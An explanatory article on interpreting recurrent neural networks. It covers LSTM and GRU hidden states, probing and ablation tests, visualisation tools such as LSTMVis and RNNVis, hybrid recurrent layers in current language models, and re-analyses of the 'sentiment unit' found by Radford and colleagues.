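# Explaining recurrent neural networks: hidden-state visualisation, sparse recovery and hidden Markov surrogates

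## What is a recurrent network's hidden state, and what would explain it?

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as text, speech or handwriting. It reads one item at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, after each one. In the simplest networks, only this vector passes from one step to the next. If a film review begins with "not" and the network's verdict at the end depends on that word, the hidden state has kept some trace of "not" through every word in between.

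Explaining a recurrent network means saying what its hidden state holds and how each new item changes it, in terms that a person can check. Every number in the hidden state can be inspected at every step, but nothing indicates what it represents. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and traced their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes this work in the field's history.

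### The update and its gates

The plainest recurrent network has this update:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1))
```

Here x_t is the vector for the item at step t, and h_(t-1) is the state from the previous step. The matrices W and U hold learned weights, which are the same at every step. The function tanh maps each coordinate to a value between -1 and 1. Each coordinate of the state is called a unit. Many networks stack several such layers, and each layer's hidden state is the input to the next.

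Training passes the error at the output backwards through the steps to find which way each weight should move. In the plain network this signal tends to fade or explode over long stretches. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the fading. An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the equations in a form that, for a single layer and without constant terms, comes to this:

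```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1))        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1))        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1))        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1))     candidate value
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t       cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                 hidden state
```

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate value is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. Because new content is added to the old cell state, a cell whose forget gate stays near 1 can hold a value over many steps, and the training signal can travel back through it almost undiminished.

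The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. It computes h_t = (1 - z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ n_t, where the update gate z_t mixes the old state h_(t-1) with a candidate n_t. A reset gate scales the old state used to compute n_t.

### What the network learns to do

Much of the work on explaining these networks uses next-character prediction. Each character enters as a vector of K positions, with a 1 in one position and 0 in the rest. K is the number of distinct characters in the text, which is 87 for *War and Peace* and 101 for the Linux kernel source code, the two texts that Karpathy and colleagues used. At every step the network turns its top hidden state into a probability for each of the K characters. The loss for that step is -ln p nats, where p is the probability it gave to the character that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one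 in a hundred gives 4.61. Uniform guessing over 87 characters gives ln 87, or 4.47. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. The training data has no labels for brackets or quotations, so a unit that tracks one can arise only because tracking it improves the predictions.

Sentiment classification provides far less guidance. The network reads a whole review, then computes the probability of a positive verdict from the final state h_T alone, as σ(w·h_T + b), where w has one weight for each unit and b is a constant. h_T must therefore contain everything the verdict depends on.

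### A cell worked by hand

Karpathy and colleagues call it a simple exercise to write down weights for a cell that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. Brackets work the same way. Suppose that "(" sets the cell to 1, that ")" sets it to 0, and that every other character leaves it alone. The cell starts at 0 and reads "a ( b c ) d":

| Character | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate g | New cell state (f × old + i × g) |
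|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0 |
| ( | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 |
| ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0 |

With the output gate at 1 throughout, the corresponding unit of the hidden state is tanh(1), about 0.76, inside the brackets and 0 outside. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a real cell gradually loses its stored value. If the weighted sum feeding the forget gate is 10, the gate is 0.99995 and the cell still holds about 0.96 after a thousand letters. If the sum is 3, the gate is 0.95 and the cell holds about 0.38 after twenty.

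### Why trained states are hard to read

The bracket cell is easy to interpret because a person designed one unit to do one task. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not favour giving each unit a single task, although cells like this do appear in trained networks.

A single word usually changes many units at once, because the matrix W has a weight from each input to every unit. The word's contribution is therefore a pattern across the state, and a plot of any one unit shows only a small part of it. One unit also responds to many unrelated words. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this polysemanticity and attribute it to a network having more features to encode than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interfering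 with it changes the network's behaviour on both.

Recurrence makes a hidden unit harder to explain because the state at step t depends on every input up to t. A unit's value at the word "good" may differ between "good", "not good" and "not only good", so a list of words with their typical activations cannot capture this dependence. Checking every possible history is also infeasible, since 87 characters can form about 25 billion billion strings of length ten.

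### Presence, use and procedure

An explanation of a hidden state can be a claim that the state contains a piece of information, that the network uses that information, or that some stated procedure reproduces the network's behaviour. These claims need different tests, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

To test whether hidden states contain a piece of information, a researcher records them, labels each with the property in question (say, whether the subject of the sentence is plural) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the state. High accuracy on new examples suggests that the information is there. But a flexible probe may instead compute the property from other information in the state. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. Only the margin by which the real accuracy exceeds the control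 accuracy counts as evidence.

A hidden state can contain information that the network fails to use. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, to recover the suffixes of Basque words, then used probes to test whether its states contained grammatical information. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, its state contained much of the information needed to predict the right one. The probes were themselves networks with two hidden layers, so they may account for part of this result.

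To show that a network uses information in its hidden state, one has to change the state and observe the output. One way is ablation, which means switching off or removing part of the network. Removing any units may do some harm, so the result needs a baseline. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) used random ablations as its baseline. A regression that predicted syntactic information from an LSTM's units identified a few with unusually large weights. Ablating these together made the network worse at matching a verb to its subject when another noun stood in between, compared with ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. Across five sets of sentences, the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052, so the effect was clear in most constructions and borderline in one.

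A finer cut removes a direction instead of whole units. If a probe reads a property along the direction w, the state with that direction erased is

```
h' = h - (h·w / |w|²) w
```

and the network carries on from h'. If performance then collapses, the network was probably using what lay along w, provided the erasure did not damage something else as well. If performance holds, little follows, because a second copy of the information may lie elsewhere in the state. Barez and colleagues describe this method as amnesic probing.

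Changing a hidden state can also correct the information in it. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read grammatical number from the states of an LSTM language model, then used that information to adjust the states while the model processed difficult sentences. The model's accuracy on number agreement rose by a large margin, which would not be explained by information that the probes could read but the model did not use.

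A claim about procedure usually takes the form of a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network in order to explain it. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) built early surrogates with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. They judged the trees by accuracy, which is how well a surrogate's outputs match the truth, and by fidelity, which is how closely they match the network's outputs. Suppose a network and a surrogate each classify 90 of 100 reviews correctly as yes or no. They agree on all 100 if they err on the same ten reviews, but on only 80 if they err on different ones. In the second case, the surrogate reproduces none of the network's mistakes, which may be exactly what we wanted to explain.

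A surrogate can match a network's output on every test input and still follow the wrong procedure. For example, a cell that counts brackets, adding 1 at "(" and subtracting 1 at ")", produces 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 on "a ( b c ) d", exactly like the switch in the table. The two differ only on nested brackets: on "( ( a ) b )" the switch gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the counter gives 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0. Barez and colleagues call the general problem, that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, the proxy fidelity problem. One remedy they discuss is to swap matching parts of the internal state between two inputs, in both the surrogate and the network, and check whether both respond in the same way.

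The explanations so far are made after training. One can instead build a model whose parts have a readable meaning from the start, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the decision tree as the standard example. But this can reduce accuracy. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must route its computation through a fixed list of human concepts, so it loses accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Barez and colleagues report that newer variants recover the accuracy by letting the bottleneck carry extra information, some of which is not interpretable. Researchers therefore still need to test, after training, whether a unit has the meaning its designer intended.

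### Recurrence in current language models

The transformer, the design behind most large language models, is not recurrent. Its attention layers store a record for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and use all of them at each step, so the computation required grows with the length of the text. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with recurrent layers, whose state has a fixed size. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes these models as gaining momentum across the field, and Zeng, Feng and Chen's *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H among the released examples. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and the two Granite models in their study have four attention layers out of forty. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* traces the compressed running summary in these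 recurrent layers back to the LSTM. Barez and colleagues consider how such layers store and update information to be an open question.

The state in these layers is a matrix. Qwen3.5 uses an update called Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. In the orientation that Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, uses to train sparse autoencoders on matrix states, it reads:

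```
S_t = a_t (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + b_t k_t v_t^T
```

S_t is the matrix state after token t. The key k_t is a vector used as an address, and the value v_t is the vector to store there. I is the identity matrix, and the superscript T turns a column vector into a row, so k_t v_t^T is a matrix. Two numbers between 0 and 1 control the update. The writing strength is b_t, and a_t is a decay gate that shrinks everything already in the state. Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, notes that Qwen3-Next, the forerunner of Qwen3.5, has one decay gate per head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism in a layer), while Kimi Linear learns a separate decay for each channel. To read the state, the layer forms a query vector q_t and computes S_t^T q_t.

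A two-by-two example shows what the bracketed term does. Let a_t and b_t both be 1. Writing the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) fills the first row of an empty state. Writing (7, 1) later under the same key erases that row before filling it, so a query of (1, 0) returns (7, 1). The second row, which belongs to the key (0, 1), doesn't change. Mamba-2, the recurrent layer in Granite, lacks the erasing term, so the same two writes would add up to (10, 6) unless the decay gate had shrunk the whole state between them.

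Yang and colleagues combined decay with targeted erasing in Gated DeltaNet because decay weakens everything in memory at the same rate, and targeted erasing can't clear the memory quickly when the subject changes. They tested models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of text. The model with only erasing scored 18.6%, Mamba-2, which uses only decay, scored 56.2%, and Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%.

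The state is still hard to read. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, each layer has sixteen heads, and one head's state has 16,384 entries, whereas the one-layer LSTMs that Karpathy and colleagues studied had at most 512 cells. Each key in the Qwen model has 128 entries, so at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular, and different writes must overlap over a long text.

The tests for use do carry over, but Zeng and colleagues found a case where ablation alone would have been misleading. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the partner of one word. The model's recurrent layers come in blocks of three, with an attention layer after each block. Zeroing the output of the earliest block cut accuracy to 0.01. Zeroing the block just before the attention layer where retrieval first appears left accuracy at 1.00, which alone would have suggested that the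 block played no part in the task. But that layer's attention to the correct pair had fallen from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers had compensated.

Zeng and colleagues tested the block's role by copying its output at the final position from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, but copying the output of the earliest block never did, even though the model needed that block. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks the backup, removing the block before the corresponding attention layer alone reduced accuracy to 0.13.

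## What do single hidden units show when plotted over text?

The simplest way to inspect a recurrent network is to pick one unit, run the network over a passage and colour each character by the unit's value at that point. A person then looks for a rule that fits the colours. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues did this for character models of *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, and found LSTM cells that follow the structure of the text. Later tools made the search faster and covered more units at once. All these methods give good evidence about what a state contains but much weaker evidence about how the network uses it.

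### Cells in a novel and in source code

Karpathy and colleagues chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. One is a novel, with about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and the other is about 6.2 million characters of Linux C code, full of nested brackets and indented blocks. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one to three layers and up to about 1.3 million weights, and took their pictures from the best LSTMs. Each character's colour shows tanh(c), where c is the cell's value, from red at -1 to blue at +1.

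One cell works as a line-length counter. Its activation starts high at the beginning of a line and falls a little with each character until the next newline, which in the novel comes about every 70 characters. Other cells switch on inside quotations, inside strings and comments, or inside the brackets that follow an "if" in the code. Another cell's activation rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

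LSTMs were known to be capable of containing a quotation cell, but it was unclear whether training on real text would produce one. Training propagated errors back through at most 100 characters, so the weights could not adjust directly to longer dependences. One quotation cell nevertheless stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, because the rule "keep the old value until a closing mark" is the same for a quotation of any length, but they did not test it.

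Most cells were not readable in this way. The 2015 paper does not report what share were, but Karpathy's rough estimate was 5%. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, who use hidden Markov models to explain recurrent networks, report about 10%. Karpathy gave no rule for deciding which cells count as readable, so it is hard to tell whether the two figures disagree.

### Evidence from the gates

A cell can hold a value for a long time only if its forget gate stays close to 1. Karpathy and colleagues ran the networks on test text and counted how often each gate was below 0.1 (left-saturated) or above 0.9 (right-saturated). They plotted each gate as a point, with the right-saturated fraction on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated fraction on the vertical. A gate that is nearly always open appears in the bottom right corner, and one that mostly takes middle values appears near the origin.

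Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate was always open or always shut either, so every cell passed on some of its content at least some of the time. This matters for interpreting the coloured pictures, which show the cell state rather than the hidden state.

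In all the models, the first layer's gates mostly took middle values, unlike those in the other layers, and Karpathy and colleagues say they struggle to explain why. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gates were rarely near 0 and the reset gates hardly ever near 1, so this layer made little use of its previous state.

The threshold of 0.9 is too low to establish long memory on its own. A forget gate fixed at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, but the cell would keep only 15% of its value after 20 characters and practically nothing after 230. To keep half its value over 230 characters without being rewritten, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997, which would appear at the same point on the saturation plot as a gate fixed at 0.91.

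### What the comparison with n-gram models adds

A coloured passage does not show whether long-range information improves the network's predictions. For that, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the same n characters in the training text. An n-gram model cannot use anything further back. These are the average losses on test text, in nats, where lower is better:

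| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux source |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 previous character | 2.399 | 2.702 |
| n-gram, 5 previous characters | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| n-gram, 9 previous characters | 1.194 | 0.933 |
| n-gram, 20 previous characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Recurrent network | 1.077 | 0.840 |

The figure for the novel comes from a three-layer GRU and the figure for the code from a two-layer LSTM. Karpathy and colleagues use the LSTM figure in their comparison, although their three-layer GRU did slightly better on the code, at 0.829. The gap of 0.118 nats on the novel means that the recurrent network assigned the correct character a probability about 12% higher on (geometric) average. On the code, the gap of 0.049 nats means a probability about 5% higher. The recurrent networks were also far smaller, at no more than 11 megabytes compared with 3 gigabytes for the 20-gram model.

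Karpathy and colleagues call these averages weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. On the novel, the n-gram model gained nothing when its window grew from 7 characters to 20, because long strings rarely recur exactly and counting them helps little. A network can do better by treating similar contexts alike, even without a longer memory. The smoothing method in the n-gram models was also designed for words, not characters.

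Their test on closing braces is much stronger. In C code a "}" ends a block that began with "{", often tens or hundreds of characters earlier. They grouped the closing braces in the test text by this distance and averaged the probability each model gave to the brace. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly ahead. Beyond that, the opening brace was outside the 20-gram model's window, and that model's average probability stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's lead grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. So the LSTM used information from outside the 20-character window, but used it less well as the distance increased.

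They also sorted the errors of their best LSTM on the novel, counting as an error any character to which the network gave a probability below 0.5. It made about 140,000 errors in 330,000 characters. An n-gram model with a window of at most nine characters would have corrected 18% of them, and 37% came just after a space, a quotation mark or a newline, where the network must predict a new word. Another 6% were in words that had already occurred in the recent text. If the network failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed the second time too, so it was not keeping a usable record of recent words.

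A small LSTM with one twenty-sixth as many weights as the larger network made about 44,000 more errors, and a short n-gram model could fix 36,000 of these. The larger network's advantage was therefore mostly in short-range prediction. The quotation and bracket cells produce the clearest plots, but they may account for only a small part of what the network learned.

### Finding passages with the same active units

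Karpathy and colleagues started from a cell and looked for text that explained it. LSTMVis, a tool from Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, starts from a piece of text and looks for the units involved. It draws every unit as a line across the words. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold ℓ, and the tool picks out the units that stay at or above ℓ throughout:

```
S1 = { c : h_(t,c) ≥ ℓ for every step t in the selected phrase }
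S2 = { c : h_(t,c) ≥ ℓ for every step t in another passage }
```

Here h_(t,c) is the value of unit c at step t. The user can also require the units to be below ℓ on the word before or after the phrase, which removes units that are on all the time. LSTMVis then computes S2 for other passages and ranks them by how many units they share with S1. Ties go to the passage with fewer additional active units. If the phrase activates units 3, 17 and 40, a passage that activates 3, 17, 40 and 52 shares three units and ranks above one that activates only 3 and 17. It also ranks above a passage that activates 3, 17, 40, 52, 60 and 71, which shares the same three but has more extras. LSTMVis lists the top 50 matches, and the user can colour their words by part of speech or any other annotation.

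Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which each digit gives the current nesting depth, up to four. They selected a phrase at depth four, and the matching units picked out other depth-four stretches of varying lengths. The network had to represent depth to predict the digits, so this result mainly tested the tool.

Strobelt and colleagues tested the tool on real text using a two-layer LSTM with 650 units, trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which started with different words, and selecting "has invited" returned openings of verb phrases. They point out that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis suggested by such matches, so they worked outside it, computing S1 for every noun phrase and verb phrase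 in an annotated part of the corpus and projecting the resulting on-off patterns onto two dimensions. The noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. Because this follow-up included all the phrases, its result does not depend on hand-picked examples, but it does not show whether the network uses the noun-phrase pattern to predict words.

Sets of units usually carried the meaning in these networks. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units were rarely interpretable in text or biological data, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Music was an exception, because in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on when a standard progression began and stayed on until it resolved.

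With a positive threshold ℓ, a unit that moves to -0.9 inside every quotation never counts as active, even though it carries as much information as one that moves to +0.9. The sign of a unit in an LSTM is arbitrary, so we expect the threshold to miss many informative units in this way.

### Averaging a unit's response to each word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a tool called RNNVis that summarises all units over a whole dataset. It measures how much each word changes each unit. Because the same word can have different effects after different histories, RNNVis takes an average, called the expected response:

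```
s(w) = E[ h_t - h_(t-1) | the word at step t is w ]
```

In practice, the expected response to a word w is the mean of the observed changes in the hidden state over all occurrences of w, a vector with one entry per unit. For an LSTM, the tool uses changes in the cell state instead. Ming and colleagues chose changes rather than values because the final state is the sum of all the changes if the state starts at zero, so each word's change can be treated as its contribution to the output. The tool explains a unit by listing the words that produce its largest expected responses, positive or negative.

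The averages form a table of words against units, and RNNVis groups the words and units simultaneously, which is called co-clustering. It links words to units in a network, weights each link by the unit's expected response to the word, and groups strongly linked words and units together. The display shows each group of units as a "memory chip" and each group of words as a word cloud.

RNNVis builds its clusters from average responses alone, and averaging can hide the kind of cell that made unit plots famous. In a text that uses the same mark to open and close quotations, the mark raises a quotation cell by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half. The cell's expected response to the mark is therefore 0, even though no other character controls the cell. RNNVis also displays the spread of the responses, and a user who looked there would see the two groups.

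#### The case studies

The first case study compared networks trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, trained without grammatical labels, prepositions such as "with" and "for" fell into one cluster and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another. Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

Ming and colleagues then compared architectures with 600 units per layer. The plain recurrent network changed its state much more at each word than the LSTM did, and they suggested that the LSTM's smaller updates contribute to its longer memory. The GRU's responses were closer in shape and range to the LSTM's than to the plain network's, and they proposed that this explains why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. In their own tests, however, the GRU's performance was closer to the plain network's. Test perplexity,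 which is e raised to the average loss per word, was 116.4 for the GRU, 119.9 for the plain network and 93.5 for the LSTM.

For the second case study, they trained a GRU with 50 units to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 reviews of fewer than 100 words. Two clusters were enough to separate positive words such as "love" and "awesome" from negative ones such as "never" and "not". They then compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in reverse order. The word "though" moved one cluster of units much further towards negative in the first sentence than in the second, and they concluded that the GRU had learned to treat the same word differently depending on context.

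The GRU's update equation allows a simpler explanation. Each step changes a unit's value by z(n - h), where h is the old value, n the candidate and z the update gate. If "though" carries no sentiment and always gives z = 0.3 and n = 0, a unit at 0.8 after "I love the food" falls by 0.24, while a unit at -0.2 after "not helpful" rises by 0.06. The responses differ only because the starting values differ. Replacing "though" with "and" in both sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

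RNNVis did help uncover a flaw in the training data. One of the experts became suspicious because the word clouds lacked obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst". The training data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one. After Ming and colleagues balanced the data and retrained the model, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. They do not say whether balancing also changed the test reviews, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the change in the clouds.

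#### What the experts said

The experts in both case studies were co-authors of the paper. Ming and colleagues also interviewed four outsiders, two machine-learning researchers and two graduate students. After an introduction to the tool, each explored the two Yelp networks and guessed which one performed better. All four were right, which would happen one time in sixteen by chance. They said the second network captured more obviously negative words. One participant said the tool was more helpful for debugging than training logs alone, and another at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network. The participants also asked to see the network's predictions alongside the sentence display, which would have connected changes in the state to the output.

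The guessing task shows that people could use the display to tell a better network from a worse one. They did not have to predict what either network would do with a new review, which would have been a better test of whether they understood the networks.

### Trajectories and isolated cells

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf, 2021) plots the whole hidden state. The tool places the state after every word of many reviews as a point on a flat map, using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close. Each review becomes a path across the map. The colour of each point shows its expected prediction, the verdict the network would give if the review stopped there. Unlike a plot of one unit, the map shows how the state relates to the output at every step.

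One example is an LSTM with 100 units and 85% accuracy on film reviews. In one review, its prediction jumped to highly positive at the name of an actress, Kristy Swanson, before the text had said anything favourable. It also ended with a positive prediction for a negative review, after the reviewer turned to a different, better film and closed with the words "academy award winner". Researchers can use such jumps to look for a bias, and could confirm one by replacing the actress's name with another and running the review again. Distances on the map of hidden states are unreliable. Garcia and colleagues show a case where the longer line on the map represented the smaller change in the actual state.

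In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) used a method that does not need readable text. They took single cells out of trained LSTMs and fed them two standard signals, a sudden step and a sine wave. They used the time a cell took to settle after the step to tell whether it was fast or slow, and the size of its response to guess how much it mattered. They then tested the guess by removing each of the 128 cells in turn from the full network and measuring the error.

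The guess that cells with stronger responses matter more held best for networks that classified handwritten digits or forecast carbon dioxide levels, where removing those cells did more damage. When Hasani and colleagues removed cells from a network that classified protein structure, the error stayed about the same whichever cell they removed. They also found that responses to the sine wave shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N in networks with N cells. If a cell's response reflects its importance, single cells matter less in larger networks, and explaining them one at a time explains less of the whole. A weakness of testing a cell in isolation is that it no longer receives signals from the other cells, which help control its gates in the real network. Hasani and colleagues accept that their test signals reveal only part of a cell's behaviour.

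### From a picture to a mechanism

The main problem with a coloured passage is that someone chose the unit from hundreds, the passage from a long text, and usually the rule after seeing the colours. If a unit with no special role had a 2% chance of appearing to follow some familiar pattern in a short excerpt, about ten units in a layer of 512 would do so. Karpathy's estimate that 5% of units are readable would give about 26 in such a layer, so the estimate means little until we know how often meaningless units look meaningful. None of these papers measures that rate.

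An untrained network is one possible baseline. Karpathy and colleagues started training from weights between -0.08 and 0.08, which puts a forget gate close to 0.5. A cell with that gate keeps about a thousandth of its value after ten characters. Some cells in the untrained network might well seem to respond to spaces or vowels, because recent characters still affect them, but none could stay on through a quotation of 230 characters. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a unit that follows the last few letters, but it is unlikely to explain the long quotation cell.

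Selected passages also hide a unit's mistakes. Suppose quotations make up 20% of a text, and a cell is on for 90% of the characters inside them and 10% of those outside. Among every 100 characters, it is on for 18 inside quotations and 8 outside, so nearly a third of its activity falls outside quotations. A passage chosen for its long quotation would show very few of these errors. Researchers can measure them by specifying the rule first and then scoring the unit on text not used to choose it, counting both the quoted characters it misses and the unquoted ones it responds to. Karpathy and colleagues had about 300,000 test characters for each text, but report no such score for any cell.

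Even a perfect score would only show that the cell contains the information. The network might close its quotations using other cells, while this one only changes along with them. The closing-brace test shows that the network as a whole uses long-range information, but it does not identify the cells responsible. To test whether the network relies on the quotation cell, one could hold that cell at its "off" value inside quotations and measure how far the probability of a closing mark falls. Doing the same to randomly chosen cells would provide a baseline, as in the ablation study of number units. This kind of test is especially important when a single unit appears to track something as broad as the sentiment of a whole review.

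## Does one unit hold the sentiment of a review?

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit whose value separates positive film reviews from negative ones almost as well as all 4,096 units of its network together. A later re-analysis showed that the other units contain most of the same information, so a classifier can work without the sentiment unit. The re-analysis did not test whether the language model itself can work without it.

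### A unit in a model of product reviews

The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that uses different weights to update its state for each input character. It learned to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews (in ordinary English text, one byte is one character). The training data contained 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes, and no sentiment labels. After a month of training on four graphics processors, the network's loss was 1.12 bits per byte, so it assigned the correct byte a probability of about 0.46 on average (geometric mean).

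Radford and colleagues then ran the network over labelled reviews, recorded its cell state at the end of each one, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label. They added an L1 penalty, so training minimised

```
classification loss + λ (|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_4096|)
```

where w_i is the weight on unit i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead.

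Suppose that unit A is +1 after positive reviews and -1 after negative ones, that unit B is +0.5 and -0.5, and that the classifier needs a score of 2 for a positive review. A weight of 2 on A alone gives this score, and so do weights of 1.6 on A and 0.8 on B. The L1 penalty is 2 for A alone and 2.4 for the mixture, so it favours using the single unit. The L2 penalty is 4 for A alone and 3.2 for the mixture, so it favours spreading the weight. An L1 penalty also helps the classifier ignore thousands of irrelevant units when there are few labelled examples. It worked better than L2 in that setting, which suggested to Radford and colleagues that only a few units mattered. When they compared the units' contributions on several datasets, one unit stood out.

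On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values form two clearly separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains.

The figures support the weaker conclusion that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit provides. Those units may still contain the same information. In the example above, unit B separates the reviews perfectly, yet the L1 penalty gives it a weight of zero.

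### Fixing the unit while the network writes

The network predicts text, so it can also generate it by sampling one byte at a time. Radford and colleagues generated reviews with the sentiment unit fixed at +1 or -1 at every step. Fixing it at +1 produced praise for hammocks and trousers, while -1 produced complaints about blank packages and wasted money. This difference is evidence that the network uses the unit.

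Setting the unit to -1 did not remove all praise from the generated text. One sample opens with "Great little item" before describing a problem fitting it to a crib, and another calls the product great and then broken. Radford and colleagues suggest that the stray praise may come from the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a few random samples and did not count how many had the intended sentiment. The test also held the unit at +1 or -1, the limits of a hidden unit's range, so it imposed a stronger and steadier signal than an ordinary review would.

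Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested a network of the same design in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave it 1,000 real reviews as openings, generated 20 new reviews from each, and used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate, to check whether each new review kept the original sentiment. On Amazon reviews, fixing the sentiment unit raised the share that did from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without fixing the unit and 70.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The unit therefore influences what the network writes, but on this evidence only moderately and not for every kind of review.

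Radford and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 598,000 Yelp reviews, but accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as much labelled data improved it by little more than one percentage point. The final accuracy, 95.22%, was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. The researchers pointed out that Yelp reviews discuss hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention, and that a simple classifier on a fixed representation must stop improving at some point. They also suspected that a network processing text byte by byte relies mostly on the last few sentences of a long review.

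### Removing the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the published weights of the same network. They trained classifiers with all the units, with every unit except the sentiment unit, and with the sentiment unit alone. Their accuracies, in per cent, on four sets of reviews were:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
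|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly. The bottom row also qualifies the 2017 result, because the sentiment unit alone comes within a point of the full state only on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as the texts in the other sets. On the three sets of short texts, its accuracy is about three points lower than the full state's, which on the Stanford data means 39% more errors.

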